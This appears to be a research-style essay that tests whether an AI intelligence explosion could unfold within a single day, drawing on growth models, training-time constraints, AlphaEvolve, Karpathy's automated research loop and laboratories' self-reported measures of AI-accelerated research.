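These figures for language models date from January 2024. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras make chips designed to produce each token with less delay. Another participant in the discussion calculated that more specialised hardware, with a separate circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections, might run the model one to two million times faster than a brain. It would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as a single H100. A sceptic replied that a chip with enough circuits for a human brain would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to about 300,000 cycles a second.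 The participant who made the estimate answered that engineers would use thousands of smaller chips joined by optical links.

That exchange doesn't rule out much faster thinking in the long run. But new chips take months or years to arrive, so a one-day takeoff has to run on chips that are already installed.

### How far reasoning can go without experiments

Faster thought doesn't shorten an experiment or a training run. If a test takes three days on the available chips, an AI that thinks instantly still has to wait three days for the result. The participant who proposed the giant chip also argued that the physical world would limit research at speed-ups far below a million. The one-day forecast therefore depends heavily on the commenter's condition that reasoning alone is enough.

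Thinking speed often sets the pace of work in mathematics. It nearly does in some programming, because a program can check in seconds whether a faster version of some code gives the same answers. Easy gains in the AI's own code are therefore a realistic part of the story, and they don't require a superintelligence, since a human-level programmer could find them. But these gains run out, because code can't use more than a chip's full capacity.

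Designing a better learning algorithm is harder to do by thought alone, because nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which design will learn best. An AI might discover such a theory, and research would then need far fewer experiments. But that would be one of the field's greatest advances, so a story in which an AI makes it in a single morning is circular in the same way as the original one-day story.

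The commenter's best idea is to have an AI search the old experiment records. A large laboratory has already paid for thousands of training runs, and no person has time to compare them all. An AI could go through the whole archive in a day, because it can read many pages at once instead of processing them word by word as it does when writing. Any competent researcher could do the same with enough time. But the records cover only what people thought to try. They might well show that several known improvements work better together, but they are much less likely to reveal a design that nobody has tested. The laboratory would also have to train a new model to confirm the finding and benefit from it.

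The AI would also need to learn from something better than human work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now improve their training data by drawing on human experts, but that AI will have to make its own data once it surpasses those experts. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it, since models can already learn beyond human level by trial and error. However, trial and error takes computing time, which would be scarce in a one-day takeoff.

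### Growth that comes in steps

An AI has to finish an improvement before it can use it, but the usual growth equations, including the one for software research, treat improvement as continuous. In an August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Ord works out what difference this makes.

He compares the process to the howl from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Those steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but a step in AI research can last months or years.

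Let $A_n$ be the AI's ability after $n$ cycles, and let $f$ be the gain that an AI of a given ability can make in one cycle. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Suppose that each cycle adds the square of current ability, and that ability starts at 1. In the continuous equation, $dA/dt = A^2$, ability becomes infinite after the time of one cycle. In the stepwise version, it has only doubled by then. Over five cycles, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That is far faster than exponential growth, but ability always stays finite, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

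A graph of ability can therefore have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it shoots up to infinity, only if the cycles themselves keep getting shorter. Ord proves that this requires two conditions. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain it brings, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

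He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradox about infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. An asymptote requires both. If the cycles never get shorter than some minimum, their total length is infinite and there is no asymptote, however large the gains. If the Zeno condition holds, even gains that shrink from cycle to cycle can produce an asymptote.

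Ord contrasts two cases. In the first, cycle lengths fall as $1/n$, and each cycle multiplies ability by $2^A$, a factor that grows with ability. There is no asymptote, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ has no finite sum. In the second, cycle lengths fall as $1/n^{1.01}$, and there is an asymptote even though the $n$th cycle adds only $1/n$ to ability.

The two cases also show that we can infer little about a process's speed from whether it has an asymptote. If the first cycle takes an hour, the process without an asymptote completes about 15 billion cycles on its first day. The process with an asymptote takes about four days to reach it and makes small gains for most of that time.

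Continuous models can also grow faster than exponentially without an asymptote. Suppose each of $A$ AI researchers contributes in proportion to $\log A$ because they learn a little from one another. The rate of progress is then proportional to $A\log A$, and the number of researchers grows as an exponential of an exponential. Such growth is a narrow special case in continuous models, but Ord argues that it becomes the default once cycles have a minimum length.

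### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a simple model of shrinking cycles, which Ord describes. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research that makes them faster. The next doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the following one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

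$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the speed doesn't double each time. If the $n$th generation of computers is $n^2$ times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2 years, 6 months, 81 days and so on, and the total is about 3.3 years. If it is only $n$ times as fast, the total is infinite.

In Solomonoff's model, infinitely many doublings take place in the last 24 hours of the four years. But by the time that day begins, the takeoff has already lasted nearly four years and the computers are about a thousand times faster than at the start.

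If improvement cycles have a minimum length, speed does not become infinite. Suppose that nobody can design and build a new generation of chips in less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but each later one takes a month. Speed then still grows about 4,000-fold every year. Ord adds that the simple model leaves out the growing effort that better chips have required.

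### How short a cycle can get

Ord gives different cycle lengths for different kinds of improvement. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar ranking, with the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which needs new factories.

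An AI that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold would probably make some progress and then stall, because the model inside would stay the same and a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. This limits the most obvious route to a one-day takeoff, which relies on these very short cycles. Ord thinks each kind of improvement takes some minimum time, even if AI shortens it a great deal.

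He considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through the following phases:

0. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
2. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
3. The AI approaches a limit, and progress levels off.

Progress in the last phase could stop before reaching the highest intelligence possible because of the chips, the training data, the design of neural networks, or a flaw in the AI that started the process.

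Early measurements won't be much help in predicting how far the explosion will go. If an AI's ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it would seem to be approaching a vertical asymptote. But if the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and would never become infinite. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI never failed at the kinds of task it tests, but the AI might still learn more slowly than a person. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report how long their cycles take, especially for pretraining and training by trial and error.

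A takeoff can be fast even if the growth curve has no asymptote. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Showing that growth can't become infinite therefore wouldn't settle whether it can go far enough in a day to produce superintelligence.

### A one-day budget

Suppose that one improvement cycle takes an hour and makes the AI 10% more efficient. Twenty-four cycles then multiply its efficiency by

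$$1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$$

A tenfold gain in a day would still be well below the 400-fold increase that Greenblatt equates with two years of progress. Reaching 400-fold in 24 cycles would require a gain of about 28% per cycle.

| Length of one cycle | Cycles in a day | Total gain at 10% per cycle | Gain per cycle needed for 400-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 144 | About 900,000-fold | 4% |
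| 1 hour | 24 | 10-fold | 28% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 12 hours | 2 | 1.2-fold | 20-fold |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1.1-fold | 400-fold |

The cycles might also get shorter during the day. If the first takes an hour and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of ten minutes, 78 cycles fit into the day. If each cycle yields a 10% improvement, they compound to a gain of about 1,700-fold. So the arithmetic doesn't rule out a one-day takeoff. The hard part is finding dozens of improvements in a row that are each worth 10% and take an hour or less to discover, test and install.

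At the rates of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues report, the whole field takes about three to five weeks to make a 10% gain and seven to twelve weeks to make a 28% gain. An AI would have to make a gain of that size every hour. It might manage this in some early cycles, because optimizing neglected code for the first time often brings large savings. In later cycles, it would have to find equally large gains in code it had already improved many times.

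Retraining the model from scratch every hour would first require a training method roughly 2,000 times better, as in the original one-day story. So hourly cycles would have to rely on changes that leave most of the model as it is.

### Training time and the ways around it

Eth and Davidson note in their Forethought report on automated research that progress could be much slower if every new generation of AI needs months of pretraining. They suggest that an AI could avoid this delay by concentrating on scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that follows pretraining. It could also find ways to modify parts of an existing model without retraining the whole, or move to a different kind of AI that needs less training.

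Laboratories could also choose shorter training runs. They now let runs last for months partly because a competitor's model won't make theirs obsolete before it is finished. During an intelligence explosion, a competitor's model might, so they would want to finish sooner. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory with two-month runs becomes 30 times more efficient at training. It could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model larger.

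If each new model immediately found another 30-fold gain and the laboratory divided it in the same way, the later runs would take 20 days, 7 days, 2 days and so on. Together they would take 30 days, so the Zeno condition would hold. The first three would take 29 days and raise effective compute a thousandfold. This would be an extraordinarily fast takeoff, but it would still take a month, even with no time allowed for research. The field normally takes two to three years to achieve a 30-fold gain.

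Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses simple models to estimate the delay from retraining. If laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, retraining has little effect in the middle case. Software has to double about six times, instead of five, before the pace of progress doubles. The extra doubling goes into making training twice as fast. This assumes that a laboratory can spread a run over more chips. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

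The effect is larger if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. The table shows the time from full automation until the model's equations reach infinity, if software progress starts out about ten times faster than today's.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
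| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These are rough calculations, and real progress would hit some limit before becoming infinite. But the bottom row uses extreme assumptions, and even without any retraining the explosion takes more than five weeks. With 100-day training runs, Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely, unless the gains from fine-tuning and from running AI models more efficiently are large. The takeoff models leave out those gains, so they don't rule out a faster takeoff by that route.

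Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it. They think software might soon double every few days or faster. At one doubling every three days, a thousandfold improvement takes a month. For the same improvement to happen in one day, software would have to double every two and a half hours from the start.

### How many people still expect an overnight takeoff

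In early discussions, people asked whether an intelligence explosion could happen "literally overnight", but few people now find this plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. In its summary of the debate, a fast takeoff means 3 to 12 months of explosive progress in AI, and a slow one means 5 to 20 years.

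That is an informed impression, not the result of a poll about one-day takeoffs. 80,000 Hours cites expert estimates of about a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI, a figure its author finds low. A takeoff within a day can't be more likely than one within two years, so anyone who accepts the 10% has to put the chance of a one-day takeoff below that, probably far below.

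A few people still don't rule out something close to superintelligence in a single day. Byrnes's range begins at zero, but he bases this on an undiscovered algorithm rather than the switching speed of chips, and he expects even the single training run to last a couple of weeks.

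## What AI-run research has achieved so far

AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI, so there is evidence about how long a cycle of improvement takes and how much it gains. Some cycles are very short, since one experiment can take five minutes and a whole search can finish in a night or a few days.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to write better algorithms. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer first supplies instructions, an example program and an evaluator (code that scores each new version). The language models propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best programs go into a database that supplies starting points for the next round.

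AlphaEvolve has improved the training of the models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it sped up one of Gemini's kernels, a routine that multiplies large matrices, by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. These are real cases of AI improving AI, but the gains are small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the field gains 1% about every three days.

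The two figures for the kernel also show how little more it could have contributed. If the kernel takes up a share $s$ of the training time, making it 23% faster saves

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,s$$

The saving was 1%, so $s$ is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened the training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are more striking. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on 20%. So an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to find an algorithm that people had missed for 56 years. This makes the discovery of a new algorithm a more plausible step in a fast takeoff, at least when a computer can check each attempt with little computation.

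The time savings are large too. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, when similar work had taken people months. But those times can leave out a lot of human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

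Outside researchers were cautious about AlphaEvolve from the start. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the mathematician Simon Frieder said that it would probably apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks that people can turn into problems for code to solve. Huan Sun, an AI researcher, wanted to see tests outside DeepMind. Other companies have since used it, and Google DeepMind says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. This is not an independent test, because Google is offering the system to businesses. Klarna's gain is also far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already put much more work into Gemini's code.

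### Seven hundred experiments in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a program that lets an AI agent run training experiments by itself. In Karpathy's (2026) loop, the agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the result is better. It then keeps or discards the change and starts again. The human writes a text file of instructions. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, adds that Karpathy's instructions included what the agent must not change and when to stop.

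Over two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. VentureBeat reports that when Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried the program on his company's data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments in one night.

The agent took only two days to find an 11% saving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that better algorithms alone cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that average pace, an 11% saving takes about six weeks, so the agent worked roughly twenty times as fast as the field. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, skilled researchers had maintained the code for months, yet the agent found a flaw they had missed.

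To produce a takeoff, though, the agent would have to keep finding gains of this size. If it could repeat its 11% saving every two days, it would need about 52 rounds, or three and a half months, to reach the 400-fold increase that Greenblatt equates with two years of AI progress. More chips could shorten the rounds, because many agents could test different changes at once, as Karpathy expects. If each five-minute round of tests produced one improvement, the agents would find 20 improvements in 100 minutes.

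The harder limit is how long agents can keep finding improvements. METR measured this on a similar task, in which agents try to speed up the training of a small model called NanoGPT. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about \$2,500 for each 1% improvement, but their returns fell much more slowly. A better agent would presumably get further before stalling, but these results are poor evidence that agents could make dozens of large gains in a row.

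Kahn also points out that Karpathy's agent was improving a different and much smaller model, not itself. Karpathy thinks every leading laboratory will use the method on its own models. He calls this "just engineering", though he admits it is more complex at that scale than in his experiment, where the agent had only 630 lines of code to work on. Some critics said he had merely rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better model designs. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet. He is right about the method, but an 11% saving is still an ordinary result.

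### Why a 52-fold speed-up does not make AI 52 times better

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains an AI model. Anthropic reports that Claude made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Claude clearly became much better at this kind of programming in eleven months. That doesn't mean Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast, because code that can be improved 52-fold must start far from optimal, and laboratories have already tuned the code they use for their largest models.

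Amdahl's law also limits the benefit. Suppose that training has two parts, each of which takes half the computing, and that AI makes one of them 52 times cheaper. The whole process then becomes

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{52}} \approx 1.96$$

times cheaper, which is less than a doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects such bottlenecks to cause "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost.

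To get a smarter model from a faster training process, and not just the same model sooner, the laboratory would have to use the saved compute for a larger run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures the return with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score, using a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold, and the paper assumes that more efficient algorithms have the same effect. If Karpathy's improvements carried over to a leading model, they would add about 0.75 points, less than the one point between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A true 52-fold gain would add about 26 points, more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus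 4.8.

An AI could also become excellent at improving code but remain mediocre at work that no program can score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that changing one component of a system doesn't necessarily improve its general research ability. But a narrow optimiser might discover something with broad effects, such as an algorithm that lets a model learn efficiently while it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts this possibility, which is the strongest argument that a takeoff could begin with a narrow optimiser. No existing system has made such a discovery.

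### The laboratories' own measures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

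The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. If each cycle has to wait for a person to notice and fix a problem, the cycle can't be much shorter than a working day.

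*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects other figures that the companies have published. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster research went. The most relevant figure is from Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers, because it measures judgement, and research taste drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

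Companies reported all these numbers themselves, and they benefit if people believe their models are powerful. Kirgis and colleagues ran a small independent test for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that writing and running the code is no longer the hard part for AI. Good research also requires deciding what to test and recognising when a result is wrong, and no evaluator can score those skills automatically.

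### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, tries to calculate whether AI's help is enough to keep progress accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can bring it about without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

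$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term, $r$, is the returns to software research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research input, $g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which is the 6.5 from the ECI. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much each additional ECI point adds to research effort. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product of the three terms to exceed 1. An AI that scores one point higher would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

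They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. In February 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of that month, so the gain per point is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9%, well short of 15%. The real value is probably lower still, because the researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point.

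They also think the loop is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over the whole period, so the newest models may add more than that per point.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024) and covers only pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can account for only a 2.1-fold yearly gain over the same period. For all of AI development, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) tenfold. The table shows the threshold each rate implies if research input triples every year. It also shows how long the field would need for the 2,000-fold gain in the one-day story.

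| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a 2,000-fold gain | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 10 years | 23% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 7 years | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 6 years | 13% |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 3.3 years | 7% |

At the highest rate, the 9% estimate would be enough to reverse the paper's conclusion. So I don't think anyone can yet be confident that the loop is too weak, although the doubtful fourfold figure makes that more likely. As with $r$, passing the threshold would show that progress accelerates but not how fast.

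### How large single advances have been

Gundlach and colleagues measured the size of individual advances by training small language models with and without each one and comparing how much computing they needed to reach the same accuracy. Most advances improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, but the gains overlapped.

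The largest advance was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which the researchers estimate made models about 352 times as efficient at the scale of training in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, contributed another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain, and the two advances together account for 88%.

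This is evidence against Genewein and colleagues' view that progress comes largely from many small changes, and it supports Yudkowsky and Byrnes, who expect a single idea to matter a great deal. However, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an older survey of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, which found that algorithms mostly improved in small steps and fairly smoothly. Language models may be different, but the 352 figure is also an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a slight error in the LSTM trend could change it a lot.

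Even if the 352-fold figure is right, the largest known advance in language models is only about a sixth the size the one-day story needs. That gain also did not arrive all at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the training scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and other studies estimate 20- to 60-fold. A 77-fold gain equals nearly two years of growth in effective compute at today's rate. The true jump was probably smaller, because the baseline is the kind of LSTM that researchers already had in 2012. Still, human researchers once found a single idea worth a year or more of progress, so a jump of that size is a path step.

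### Gains that appear only at scale

The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its errors fall faster as training compute increases. Write $C$ for the compute used to train an LSTM, and suppose that the part of its error that training can remove falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$. If a transformer's error falls as $C^{-b}$, with $b$ larger than $a$, its advantage in efficiency grows in proportion to

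$$C^{\,1-a/b}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.08 and $b$ is 0.10. The transformer's advantage then grows as $C^{0.2}$. If the two designs perform equally well in a small experiment, the transformer will be about 16 times as efficient in a run a million times larger. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gap widened from 7.9-fold at a low standard of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one.

This is a serious problem for a breakthrough that depends on quick tests. An agent that judges every idea by a five-minute run would discard a design that is no better at that size, even if it would be 16 times better in a full training run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs might do worse in small tests and better in large ones. An AI could find these only by running larger experiments, which take longer and use more of the laboratory's chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed during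 a takeoff, the AI also couldn't benefit from gains that appear only in runs too large for those chips.

One way around this is to test each design at several small sizes and compare the trends. The transformer's steeper trend showed up in models with under 30 million parameters, so an AI could look for a similar trend in other designs without a huge run. But the trend may change at larger sizes. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues misjudged how developers should divide computing between model size and data, partly because they relied on models that were too small. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the error in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's group tested and diverge in larger runs.

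Another possibility, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found designs that work best at large scale because laboratories kept building larger models, which left little reason to look for anything else. An AI with a fixed set of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, and short experiments could reveal them. Nobody knows whether such algorithms exist, and past progress on small runs appears slow. For runs of about $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years. At that rate, a 2,000-fold gain would take about 25 years, so an AI that found one in a day would have to make progress more than 9,000 times as fast as human researchers have.
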